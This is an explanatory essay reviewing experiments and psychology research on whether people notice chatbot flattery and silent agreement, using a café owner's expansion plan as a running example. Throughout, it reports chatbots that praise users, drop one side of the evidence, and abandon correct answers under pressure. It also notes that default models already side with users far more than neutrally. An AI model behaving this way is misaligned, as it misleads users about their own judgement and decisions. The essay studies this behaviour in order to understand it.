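People who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more. Sun and Wang therefore estimate that, by changing how authentic the chatbot seemed, shifting stance lowered trust in the complimentary chatbot and raised trust in the neutral one. But stance and compliments were also linked to trust in other ways. People felt less irritated by a chatbot that shifted to agree with them and were less inclined to look for flaws in what it wrote, which went with higher trust. Compliments made the conversation feel more like human contact, which also went with higher trust. So the complimentary, shifting chatbot wasn't necessarily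 the least trusted overall. Sun and Wang also didn't randomise authenticity, so something else about the conversation could have affected both the authenticity and trust ratings.

The comments help explain the scores. Twenty-six people who used the complimentary, shifting version were sceptical of it, which would be nearly half the group if the four groups were equal. One compared it to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. But a 69-year-old man in the same group praised its warmth and thought its answers had "pleasantly countered" his own, although its instructions were to take his side.

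Some users of the neutral, shifting version credited themselves for its agreement. One man noticed that it was agreeing with him but didn't think anyone had programmed it to. "I think I was making good points," he wrote. The chatbot had instructions to agree with him whether or not his points were good. The debugging students made a similar error when they blamed their prompts. Both attributed the chatbot's behaviour to something they had done, so they learned nothing about the chatbot.

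Even when asked directly whether the chatbot had adjusted its opinions to match theirs, people rated the shifting versions only modestly higher than the steady ones, at 4.58 versus 4.01 out of 7. The shifting versions had first given users a balanced overview and then dropped half of it. That should make agreement easier to spot than usual, because a chatbot rarely sets out its own position before hearing the user's.

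Users seem to notice flattery when it takes the form of overt praise, but mostly miss it when a chatbot silently agrees with them. This fits the questionnaire results from *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, where readers trusted a chatbot less if it seemed obsequious, but not if it agreed uncritically. Praise alone didn't make people suspicious, but praise combined with agreement did. The complimentary chatbot that kept presenting both sides scored 4.03 for authenticity, almost the same as the neutral one that shifted toward the user's view.

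Silent agreement may also entrench people's views more. Among people who started with a definite opinion on self-driving cars, 73% of those who used the neutral, shifting version kept or strengthened it, compared with 57% of those who used the neutral version that presented both sides. The comparison was exploratory, and attitudes across the whole sample didn't change significantly, so this evidence is only suggestive.

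### Agreement that passes for neutrality

Political conversations offer stronger evidence that users can miss flattery. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Participants viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

In the first experiment that Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their view, and another with a chatbot instructed to question it. A third group used the model without special instructions, and a control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and switched the topics to abortion, immigration and healthcare. The samples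 had a reasonable balance of Democrats and Republicans, so the result doesn't just reflect one party's view of chatbots.

People correctly saw a slant in the disagreeable chatbot, which had instructions to push against whatever they believed, but they missed the equivalent slant in the chatbot that supported their beliefs. This makes sense if people judge bias by comparing what they hear with what they think is true. Someone who believes that gun laws should be stricter will hear three arguments for stricter laws as a fair summary of the facts, while an opponent would hear the same arguments as propaganda.

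In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some of the agreeing chatbots supplied facts about the topic, while others only affirmed the person's view, and the disagreeing chatbots were divided in the same way. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain people's attitudes became, while validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation. If this carries over to other kinds of advice, one-sided facts do more to change people's minds than validation, which is easier to notice. The café owner would then be influenced more by the four reasons for optimism than by the word "brilliant".

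This has limits. Bias and flattery are different, and a person could think a chatbot fair on gun control and still find it ingratiating. Political opinions are also unusually close to people's identities, so one-sidedness may be easier to notice in a reply about a lease.

### When the default already flatters

The chatbots in these experiments had instructions to agree, but ordinary ones often agree without them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that, across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This makes flattery harder to notice, because the chatbot people would use as a standard of normal behaviour flatters them too.

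Naveed and Fain published the clearest evidence on this in November 2026. Besides running the policy discussions, they tested the four versions of their model directly. All four scored between 53% and 55% on general knowledge questions without user pressure, but their scores diverged once a simulated user began arguing for wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also compared the feedback each version gave on arguments, poems and mathematical work when the user said they really liked the piece and when they didn't say so. A version that ignored the remark would give warmer feedback with it than without it about 50% of the time.

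| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Feedback warmer when the user likes the work | Policy discussions that lowered the user's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | 65.2% | 13.9% |
| Default | 59.6% | 94.7% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 91.6% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 90.4% | 9.7% |

The strongly sycophantic version was far quicker than the default to give up a correct answer. But in praising work that the user liked, the default was already about as responsive as the versions told to flatter. In separate tests, the default also sided with the user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

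People rated the default and the two sycophantic versions about the same. After statistical adjustment, average ratings for respect and satisfaction were within about 0.2 points of each other on a five-point scale, and trust did not differ significantly. People trusted the accuracy-first version, which held up best under pressure, less than the default. These results don't prove that people couldn't tell the default from a sycophant, since each person used only one version and nobody asked them about flattery. A discussion of single-use plastics also gives a user little chance to see how easily a chatbot abandons a correct answer. But a user's satisfaction or trust would not have shown whether they were talking to the default or to either of the sycophantic versions.

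People might not have detected the flattery from the results of their work either. In a second study, 198 people each drafted two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. Those with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one. Yet an automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final drafts. The emails were easy to write, and a harder task might have revealed a difference. But when drafts turn out equally good with or without flattery, users have no disappointing result to make them question the feedback.

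An experiment on relationship problems, published by Hall and Hart in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, had similar results. According to *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), an article from a Korean site, they had 438 people discuss a problem of their own with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model on its default settings. People liked and enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt that they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed replies. The default model had much the same effect as the validating chatbot on liking, enjoyment and engagement with the problem.

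### What a comparison adds

Whether people call a reply flattery presumably depends partly on what they are used to. If the café owner's chatbot has encouraged her about the menu, the posters and the staff rota, its approval of the second branch doesn't stand out, and a chatbot that began with the two closed cafés might seem rude to her. That would help to explain why people rated the accuracy-first version less respectful than the others, although its manner may also have been colder.

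In April 2025, regular users of GPT-4o could compare its new personality with the old one. The debugging students could also compare two chatbots, but most of them missed the difference. Their comparison was poor because they used the second chatbot on another program with different errors, so a change in the replies could have come from the task, the prompt or the chatbot.

A better comparison holds the question constant. When the twelve students described over-agreeable chatbots from everyday life, they told similar stories of a chatbot that gave inconsistent answers to keep agreeing. Two contradictory replies to the same question are hard to blame on a badly worded prompt. The café owner could get this kind of evidence by starting a new conversation and describing the plan as a rival's. If the chatbot then mentions the closed cafés, she has some evidence that its earlier omission was flattery.

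The claim that contrast helps people notice flattery is still an inference, because none of these experiments gave a comparison to some people but not others and then counted who noticed. A simple test would show everyone the same flattering reply about a plan, but have half of them read a frank assessment of that plan first.

People may still prefer a sycophantic AI after comparing it with others. In one of the studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, unlabelled and in random order. Asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the other participants to say they made their choice because the AI understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging AI tended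 to say that it gave the most objective advice. The two groups seem to have wanted different things from the conversation, so people who preferred the sycophantic AI hadn't necessarily mistaken it for the most objective one.

Longer exposure didn't put people off either. In the same paper's three-week study of 1,364 people, participants either discussed personal matters with one of the three kinds of AI every other day or were in a control group that had no AI. At the end, those with an AI rated how far it had validated and challenged them. Their ratings differed between the three kinds as the researchers had intended, so people could recognise validation when asked about it. But they still found the sycophantic AI more helpful than the neutral one, intended more strongly to act on its advice, and felt better understood by it as the weeks went on.

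## What research on human flattery explains

People in the three-week study could tell that a sycophantic AI had validated them, yet they found it more helpful than a neutral one. Psychologists have long known that people can recognize a compliment as insincere and still like the person more for giving it. They have also found that suspicion usually starts with a guess about what the flatterer wants, so it isn't obvious how much of this research applies to a chatbot, which doesn't have motives like wanting a pay rise.

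### The ingratiator's dilemma

People flatter others to get something from them, such as a loan, a date or a good grade. In his 1964 book *Ingratiation*, the social psychologist Edward Jones explained that the more flatterers stand to gain, the easier it is for others to guess why they are being so nice. Flattery is therefore least believable when the flatterer needs it most, which psychologists call the ingratiator's dilemma. Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* gives the typical case as a junior person flattering a senior one. Observers recognise this very easily because the junior person's dependence makes them suspect an ulterior motive.

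*The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998) reports five experiments in which participants judged someone who was pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates as extremely dislikeable and "slimy". Pleasantness to superiors alone made participants suspect an ulterior motive, and bad treatment of subordinates confirmed the suspicion. Participants also misremembered the evidence to fit, recalling the person as more likeable towards superiors than they had actually been.

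Milder suspicion leads people to discount good behaviour without condemning it. *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates* found in an experiment that people rated likeable acts more moderately when the actor directed them at a superior. They seem to have allowed for the chance that the actor was trying to win favour.

This kind of discounting makes sense because a motive is a clue to how often someone would praise a bad plan. Suppose the café owner gives her second branch a 50% chance of success, and a friend with nothing to gain would praise 90% of plans that will succeed and 30% of those that will fail. If the friend praises hers, her estimate should rise to

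0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

The estate agent who wants to let the premises might praise 95% of the good plans and 90% of the bad ones. Praise from the agent should raise her estimate only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.9) ≈ 51%.

The agent's commission affects the calculation only by making the agent praise bad plans almost as often as good ones. If training has made a chatbot praise good and bad plans as often as the agent does, its praise is just as uninformative, although it earns no commission. But someone who looks for a motive to spot empty praise would have no reason to suspect the chatbot's.

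Despite the dilemma, flattery tends to work. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, pooled the research and found that ingratiation slightly improved how people rated the ingratiator's performance, and had a significantly larger effect on how much they liked the ingratiator. *Political Skills which Increase Income*, an online article that summarises the analysis, puts it at 69 studies and gives the average effects in standard deviations:

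| Tactic | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Complimenting the other person | 0.31 |
| Agreeing with the other person's opinions | 0.23 |
| Presenting oneself well, for example by being modest | 0.15 |
| Doing favours | 0.05 |

An effect of 0.31 is modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating from people who received compliments would be higher than about 62% of the ratings from people who didn't. Agreement had about three-quarters of that effect, even though chatbot users seem to notice silent agreement much less readily than compliments.

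Ingratiation worked less well when the target saw through it, though it still had some effect. It also did much worse in real workplaces than in laboratories, and its average effect in workplaces was negative. The article's author points out in the comments that this difference disappeared once Gordon accounted for how transparent the ingratiation was, and suggests that close colleagues can more easily tell when someone is behaving differently. A chatbot that has flattered its user from the first day shows no such change in behavior.

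### Targets and onlookers

Gordon also found that the effects of ingratiation depended on whether the person judging it was the target or an onlooker. Onlookers are usually more suspicious. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) explains this difference by what each has at stake. A compliment pleases its target and makes them feel they owe something in return. It also tends to match what targets already think of themselves, so they often don't examine the motive. Onlookers get none of this and are freer to ask what the flatterer is after.

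People might like a flatterer because they believe the compliment, or they might doubt it and enjoy it anyway. Only in the first case have they failed to notice the flattery. Vonk studied both possibilities in a 2002 paper, *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*. The college students in these experiments generally liked people who praised them whether or not they thought the praise was true, according to *Flattery may get you somewhere with employees*, an article in the safety magazine ISHN. If belief does play a part, self-esteem should make some difference, since people find praise easier to believe when it matches their opinion of themselves.

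Onlookers can also misjudge whether flattery has worked. Across seven studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in total, Rogers and colleagues found that people often thought a leader who did favours for a flatterer had naively fallen for the flattery, and rated the leader as less competent. But a leader can recognise flattery and grant the favour for another reason. Onlookers tend to assume that anyone who shared their suspicion would have refused. Someone who watched the café owner sign the lease after a gushing reply might likewise conclude that the praise had fooled her, when she had in fact ignored it and trusted her own forecast.

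Some of the onlookers' hostility may also be envy. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied people who saw someone else receive a compliment that seemed sincere. These onlookers could think well of the flatterer on reflection, but their immediate reaction was more negative because they spontaneously compared themselves with the person being complimented. An onlooker's dislike of a flatterer is therefore poor evidence that the onlooker is good at detecting flattery.

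The gap between targets and onlookers doesn't always appear. In Cavazza and Guidetti's *Captatio Benevolentiae*, 63 Italian students read a speech by a fictional candidate for their university's administrative board. Two versions included a sentence praising the students of the department where the speech took place, either the reader's own or philosophy. Readers whose own department was praised rated the candidate significantly higher than those who read no praise. Ratings from readers who saw philosophy students praised fell in between and didn't differ significantly from either group's. Neither kind of praise made the candidate seem more manipulative or hypocritical.

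A second experiment used a political candidate and two groups with less in common, students and farmers. The researchers recruited 175 students and dropped 41 who couldn't remember whom the candidate had addressed. Praise improved the candidate's image among both the flattered group and onlookers. Cavazza and Guidetti suggest that a person who speaks warmly of others comes across as warm.

A candidate asking for votes has an obvious motive to flatter, so these results are some evidence against the idea that an obvious motive reliably makes people suspicious. But the praise was mild, and it was a single sentence addressed to a whole group. Onlookers may not think about motives unless the flattery is more blatant or they have a reason to care who receives it.

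People who read someone else's chat with an AI are onlookers too, but envy probably affects them less, because anyone can get the same compliments from the chatbot.

### From a cue to a correction

People have what marketing researchers call persuasion knowledge, which is their understanding of the tactics that salespeople and other persuaders use and of what those persuaders want. Most adults know that a shop assistant who says "that jacket was made for you" may be hoping for a sale. They don't always apply this knowledge when they are the ones wearing the jacket. Putting it to use seems to take four steps:

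1. The person meets a cue, such as a compliment that comes just before a request.
2. The cue brings a possible ulterior motive to mind.
3. The person has enough spare attention to consider whether the motive explains the compliment.
4. The person corrects the first impression, by giving the compliment less weight or thinking less of whoever paid it.

Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani tested the second and third steps in experiments published in 2000, using encounters between a customer and a salesperson. They varied how readily a sales motive would come to mind, for instance by having the salesperson compliment the customer before or after the purchase. They also compared customers, who were busy with the encounter, with onlookers, who only had to watch.

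When the motive was obvious, both groups used their persuasion knowledge to judge the salesperson. When it was less obvious, the busy customers thought the salesperson more sincere than the onlookers did. Part of the gap between targets and onlookers comes from attention. The customer is working out whether the jacket fits and what it costs, and has less attention left to think about the salesperson's motives.

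People need little thought to notice flattery when the cue is strong enough. In the last of Vonk's 1998 experiments, participants spontaneously spotted the pattern of "licking upward-kicking downward", or being nice to superiors and unkind to subordinates, regardless of how much time they had to process what they read. Campbell and Kirmani similarly found that being busy affects whether people suspect a motive mainly when that motive is hard to see.

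The correction in the fourth step can be large. Cavazza and Guidetti, reviewing several studies including Campbell and Kirmani's, say that a compliment's persuasive effect weakens or even reverses when a customer suspects an ulterior motive. A reversal goes beyond discounting the praise and can be an overcorrection, because empty praise isn't evidence against a plan.

A chatbot user is much like a busy customer with a discreet salesperson. The café owner is reading about loan terms and staffing, and no sale follows the compliment. Someone reading her transcript at leisure would have more attention free to wonder why the chatbot praises everything. Nobody has yet tested this directly by giving chatbot users a second task and measuring how much flattery they miss.

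### Flattery that still works after people dismiss it

Even a successful correction may be incomplete, as Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, then at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, showed in their advertising experiments in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants read an advertisement for a new department store that praised its readers' impeccable sense of style. The flattery was impersonal, because whoever wrote the advertisement couldn't have known how any of them dressed. Participants overwhelmingly recognised it as flattery meant to sell clothes.

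The researchers distinguished two attitudes that a person can hold at the same time. The explicit attitude is the considered opinion people give after allowing for the store's motive. The implicit attitude is their immediate, automatic reaction to the store. Participants' implicit attitudes were more favourable than their explicit ones, so allowing for the motive had not fully corrected how they felt about the store.

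The implicit attitude also better predicted how likely people said they were to shop at the store and join its club. According to Medical Economics, a trade magazine for doctors, one group of 55 students gave ratings again some days later. A passage from the paper, quoted in Neuroscience Marketing's *Flattery Will Get You Somewhere*, says that the implicit reaction could have stronger delayed effects than the corrected judgement and withstand an attack better. A person might therefore dismiss a flattering advertisement, forget the reasons a few days later, and still feel drawn to the shop. HKUST (2010) likewise says in its summary of the findings that blatant flattery can annoy customers and still leave them with a better view of the flatterer in the long term.

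Chan and Sengupta thought the reaction came from a wish to feel good about oneself, and tested this by changing how much people needed a boost to their self-esteem. Some participants wrote about something in their personality they wanted to change, and others wrote about a trait they valued. The self-criticism strengthened the effect of flattery on implicit attitudes and the self-affirmation weakened it, which supports their explanation. The writing task changed people's state for only a few minutes, so it doesn't show that any lasting personality trait makes people more open to flattery.

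The finding is one explanation for how the café owner could roll her eyes at "brilliant" and be more inclined to use the chatbot a week later. It also makes trust harder to measure, because a questionnaire records a user's considered opinion. A user who has noticed flattery might report less trust but be just as drawn to the chatbot as before.

These experiments don't directly explain why the owner's estimate of success rose from 50% to 65%. Participants kept a good feeling towards the store that had flattered them, but nobody measured whether they also thought more highly of their own taste in clothes. A warm feeling towards a chatbot might bring the owner back to it without making her any surer of her forecast. The experiments also mostly measured intentions towards a store that participants knew only from an advertisement. People making a decision over weeks, with large sums at stake,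 would have more reason and more time to correct themselves.

AI can affect what people think of themselves as well as what they think of the AI. In experiments on personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people who had talked to a sycophantic model were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. However, because the model sided with them rather than only complimenting them, it gave them an opinion to rely on as well as something pleasant to hear.

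### Computers that praise people

Researchers began testing flattery from machines long before chatbots could hold a conversation. In Fogg and Nass (1997), *Silicon sycophants*, 41 people worked with a computer on a cooperative task and received one of three kinds of feedback. One group got praise that they believed reflected their work. A second group got praise that they knew was unrelated to their performance. The third got generic feedback without praise.

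People in the second group felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than those who got generic feedback. Their responses were similar to those of people who believed the praise was sincere. The most relevant result for AI flattery is that they rated their own work more highly even though they knew the praise carried no information about it. In the café owner's case, this would mean that compliments could raise her confidence without giving her any new reasons for it.

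Fogg and Nass explained this with the idea that computers are social actors. On this view, people automatically respond to a machine that uses language as they would to a person, although they would deny it. Knowing that the machine is insincere is therefore a weak defence, because the response doesn't depend on believing that the machine means what it says.

The experiment had about 14 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of around one standard deviation or more, which is three times the average effect of compliments in Gordon's analysis. Finding no difference between sincere and meaningless praise is therefore weak evidence that the two work equally well.

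Later experiments reproduced the effect only in part. In *Experience as a moderator of the media equation*, Johnson, Gardner and Wiles (2004) gave 158 students the same three kinds of feedback. Flattery had the same effect as in the original experiment on students with a lot of computer experience, but not on those with little. Eun-Ju Lee (2008) had people play a trivia game with a computer that they knew might give wrong answers. Flattery improved only women's impressions of the computer, and only when the computer communicated through text and a cartoon character. Flattery also made participants more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less likely to follow its suggestions.

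In Lee's study, flattery made people less willing to take the computer's advice, even though some participants liked the flattering computer more. This counts against the idea that flattery works on everyone without their knowledge. If chatbot users respond in the same way, a company that measures only how much people like its product will miss a loss of influence. It is just as possible that they respond differently. The students in *Invisible Saboteurs* followed sycophantic advice about as often as corrective advice, but they mostly hadn't noticed anything wrong, while Lee's participants had a warning that the computer was fallible.

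Some studies also cast doubt on the broader theory. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers*, reported that people gave a computer kinder reviews when that same computer asked for them. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tried to reproduce this kind of politeness with robots, but their data did not support it. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, found that people in a text conversation behaved differently depending on whether they thought they were talking to a person or a computer. Neither result concerns flattery, but both make it risky to assume that people treat machines just as they treat one another.

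People may be less likely to look for motives behind a computer's praise than behind a person's. When a human teacher warmly praises a pupil for a very easy sum, the pupil may infer that the teacher has a low opinion of the pupil's ability. In *AI's Honey Trap*, Mishra (2024) looks back on his 2006 experiment on praise and blame from computers. Participants responded to a computer's praise, but they took it at face value and didn't seem to look for intentions behind it. Such users would enjoy a machine's praise about as much as a person's but examine it less.

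### No personal motive, but a commercial one

Du and colleagues give reasons both for and against expecting these findings to carry over to chatbots. They expect flattery to affect the recipient in similar ways, since people want to think well of themselves and readily accept whatever helps them do so. But chatbots lack much of what makes human flattery recognisable. A human flatterer has a known role, such as employee or salesperson, and others can judge the flattery with that in mind. A chatbot can be an assistant, an expert and a confidant within one conversation. Users also expect it to be accommodating because it is a service, so deference that would look odd in a colleague seems normal.

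Human flatterers also often take the initiative. They bring up the boss's golf or endorse an opinion before the boss has finished stating it. Chatbots mostly agree after users have revealed what they think. This gives people less to notice, because a reply that follows from what they said looks like an answer rather than an attempt to win favour. Text also lacks the forced smile and the overeager nod, although exclamation marks and emoticons can partly replace them.

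Some of these differences could make AI flattery weaker. People like human flatterers partly because they feel obliged to return a kindness, and a chatbot gains nothing from being liked back. A compliment from someone whose opinion matters socially may also mean more than one from software. But Du and colleagues argue that a chatbot could compensate by personalizing its flattery. In their example, a user plans to put all their retirement savings into one cryptocurrency. They suggest that replying "That's a great idea" would have limited influence, but that also crediting the user's expertise in finance and past attention to market trends would make the user more confident. They base this prediction on theory and have not tested it.

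The company behind a chatbot has a commercial motive, but it takes no visible part in the conversation, so users may not connect that motive with the replies they get.

Finkel and Krämer (2022), in *The robotic mentalist*, tested a version of this with 200 people, mostly students, at a German university. Each participant met Pepper, a humanoid robot that an experimenter secretly controlled from the next room. Pepper asked five questions about someone the participant wanted to buy a present for, then recommended the same three gift vouchers to everyone, for dinner in the dark, a saltwater float and a city trip. Half the participants learned that a student research project supported the robot, and the other half learned that a company selling vouchers did. The second group saw the company's logo on Pepper's screen and were recommended only its vouchers, although they had read that the robot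 would consider other sellers too.

The company's involvement made no significant overall difference to how competent, trustworthy or caring people found the robot, how well they thought the vouchers would suit the recipient or how likely they were to buy one. Participants could also give up points in a quiz for the robot's hints, and 65 people did so when the student project was behind the robot, compared with 66 when the company was. Finkel and Krämer conclude that people pay more attention to the robot than to the organisation using it, which could help companies hide their interests.

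Participants also rated their own knowledge of sales tactics on six statements, such as having no trouble understanding salespeople's bargaining tactics. Those who rated themselves higher did not react significantly more strongly to the company's involvement on any of the five measures. People's confidence in their knowledge of persuasion may be a poor guide to how much they have, or participants may have known plenty but not thought to apply it to a robot.

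The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence about motives. The commercial cue was fairly weak. Among participants who answered these questions, the company group rated the organisation's intentions as only half a point more manipulative on a seven-point scale (4.82 versus 4.32), and 54 of the 200 couldn't correctly identify the type of organisation at the end. The persuasion knowledge scale wasn't very consistent (an alpha of 0.66, where 1 is perfect). Pepper also recommended products without flattering anyone, and a company that visibly profited from each compliment might provoke more suspicion.

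Users who did suspect the company would still have trouble telling which replies to doubt. A human flatterer's motive helps with this. The café owner should discount the estate agent's praise for her plan, but she can probably believe the agent about the size of the kitchen, which she can measure. The company's motive, to keep people using the chatbot, applies to every reply, including a correct sum. Users would do better to remember that training on approval is likely to distort replies mostly when they have shown a preference or asked for an opinion of their own work.

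A chatbot does give one sign of flattery that most human flatterers would try to hide. Du and colleagues point out that a language model may switch to the opposite position within a single conversation when the user pushes back, even if the user hasn't offered a better argument. An employee who did that in front of a boss would look like a toady, but a chatbot's user can easily take the reversal to mean they won the argument, much as the man in Sun and Wang's experiment attributed the chatbot's agreement to his own good points.

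## Need for cognition and reflective thinking

Working out a flatterer's motive takes spare attention, so people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, might notice more AI flattery than people who avoid it. Psychologists separately test cognitive reflection, the ability to override a tempting wrong answer. No study appears to have tested whether either one helps people notice AI flattery, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on whether people follow wrong AI advice.

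### Enjoying thought and being good at it

Cacioppo and Petty introduced need for cognition in 1982. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire that asks people how much they agree with statements about themselves. One statement is "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much", and another describes avoiding situations that would probably call for thinking in depth. Researchers reverse the scoring for statements like these, so someone who strongly disagrees with both gets a high score. Studies of AI often use only three to five statements to save time, which makes each person's score less precise.

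The Cognitive Reflection Test, which Frederick introduced in 2005, instead gives people problems to solve and counts their correct answers. One of the three original problems asks when a patch of lily pads covered half a lake, if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole lake in 48 days. Many people think of day 24, but the answer is day 47. The original problems are now so well known that a correct answer may just mean that someone has seen them before. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) gives this as one reason for using newer ones.

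People rate how much they enjoy thinking on the questionnaire, while the test measures whether they get the answers right. The café owner might enjoy thinking about her plans and still accept the first forecast that feels right.

### Why it might help, and why it might not

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports that research in fields from advertising to health communication consistently finds that people high in need for cognition, who enjoy thinking things through, seek out more information and process it more deeply. People low in the trait are more likely to rely on surface cues, such as a source's fame or an attractive presentation. A compliment is also a surface cue, so there is some reason to expect people high in the trait to give it little weight and look for the reasons behind it.

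A flattering chatbot usually supplies reasons, and a reader can think hard about four grounds for optimism without asking what they leave out. If the owner badly wants the second branch, she may put her effort into finding a fifth ground, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, and end up surer of the plan than someone who only skimmed the reply. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts also shifted attitudes more than validation did, and a careful reader would pay more attention to the facts.

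An AI's reasons persuade people even when the AI is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while links to sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. Buçinca and colleagues add that people may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without evaluating its content. A list of reasons could therefore influence careful readers through what it says and hasty readers just by being there.

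If both lines of argument are right, need for cognition should protect people from bare compliments better than from agreement that comes with plausible reasons. Researchers could test this by giving people the same flattering verdict with and without reasons.

### Flattery and need for cognition in the same conversations

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. In its first three experiments, 671 students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then received advice on five of the questions from an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was right. Most of the students discussed each of the five with the AI, but about half of those in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint. The students also filled in a questionnaire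 on susceptibility to persuasion, which included three statements about need for cognition.

When the AI argued against a student's first answer, students one standard deviation higher in need for cognition were 3.9 percentage points less likely to switch, and their confidence moved 3.6 points less towards the AI's answer. After correction for multiple comparisons, the effect on confidence was clearly significant, but the effect on switching just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.054). None of the questionnaire's other nine subscales had a significant effect after correction.

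This is evidence that need for cognition makes people harder to persuade, which doesn't necessarily mean they have better judgement. The analysis adjusted for whether the AI was right, but Jones and colleagues don't report whether high scorers resisted wrong answers more than right ones. On the trials that allowed a fair comparison, AI advisers persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. If a higher need for cognition lowered both figures by four points, to 77% and 67%, high scorers would be harder to persuade but no better at telling good advice from bad.

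The wording of the questionnaire may explain part of the result. All three statements described a dislike of thinking, so students who tend to agree with whatever they read would score low and would probably also be easy to persuade. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because if it were, most of the other subscales would have predicted persuasion too.

Jones and colleagues also used a language model to label the persuasion tactics in each conversation. They defined flattery as complimenting a person's intelligence or reasoning ("you're really sharp"), and found it in about a third of the conversations with an AI. When the AI flattered someone in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for features of the person's own opening message, such as whether it expressed disagreement. For someone who otherwise had a 50% chance of being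 persuaded, that would mean a 71% chance. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, and they caution that something else may explain the link.

The researchers don't report whether flattery worked less well on people high in need for cognition, which is the comparison that matters most here. They have released the transcripts and data, so someone could check. That still wouldn't test whether people noticed the flattery, because in the exit survey the researchers asked how persuasive and likeable the adviser was but not whether it flattered. The AI in this analysis also disagreed with the people it flattered. The café owner's chatbot praises her and agrees with her, which gives her less reason to examine what it says.

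### Interfaces that make people think first

Most research on need for cognition and AI advice does not examine flattery. In an influential early experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people online to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much each would cut carbohydrates, but a quarter of the time it identified the wrong ingredient to remove. In some versions the suggestion appeared immediately. Others gave people a chance to think first, by making them click to see the suggestion, choose for themselves before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds.

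On the questions the AI got wrong, people with no AI picked the right ingredient to remove 49% of the time. The rate was only 8% for people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately and 27% for people whose version had them think first.

Buçinca and colleagues then split people at the median on a four-statement measure of need for cognition, and concluded that thinking first had mainly helped the high scorers. That depends on the outcome. When the AI was wrong, thinking first raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Low scorers rose from 3% to 6%, which wasn't a significant gain. But high and low scorers improved about equally at finding the right ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, respectively). The researchers also tested each group separately and don't report a test of whether the two groups' gains differed.

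From their averages, we can roughly estimate how well each group told good advice from bad. The AI was right on nine of every twelve questions, so we can calculate how often people chose its ingredient when it was right and compare that with how often they chose it when it was wrong.

| Need for cognition | Version | Chose the AI's ingredient when it was right (estimated) | Chose it when it was wrong | Gap |
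|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Immediate suggestion | 85% | 77% | 8 points |
| High | Think first | 81% | 57% | 24 points |
| Low | Immediate suggestion | 57% | 50% | 7 points |
| Low | Think first | 50% | 37% | 13 points |

When the AI's suggestions appeared immediately, people high in need for cognition followed them more often than people low in it, whether the suggestions were right or wrong, and were hardly better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites this experiment as evidence that people low in need for cognition are more likely to over-rely on AI, but with immediate suggestions they followed wrong ones less often. They weren't more discerning, since they often chose a different wrong ingredient.

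Thinking first seems to have improved discrimination in both groups, and more among high scorers. It also lowered the high scorers' trust in the AI from 3.89 to 3.56 out of 5, while the low scorers' trust stayed at 3.93. These estimates are too rough to be conclusive, but they suggest that people who like thinking don't necessarily think more when a chatbot gives them an answer within seconds, because they have little reason to.

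*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two later studies, with 264 and 210 people, in which participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. People high in need for cognition again gained more from the AI's explanations. However, they could check those explanations against the network or the text, and the café owner can't do that with a forecast. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, mentions a larger experiment at Beijing Normal University on scepticism towards ChatGPT's answers, which found a similar effect.

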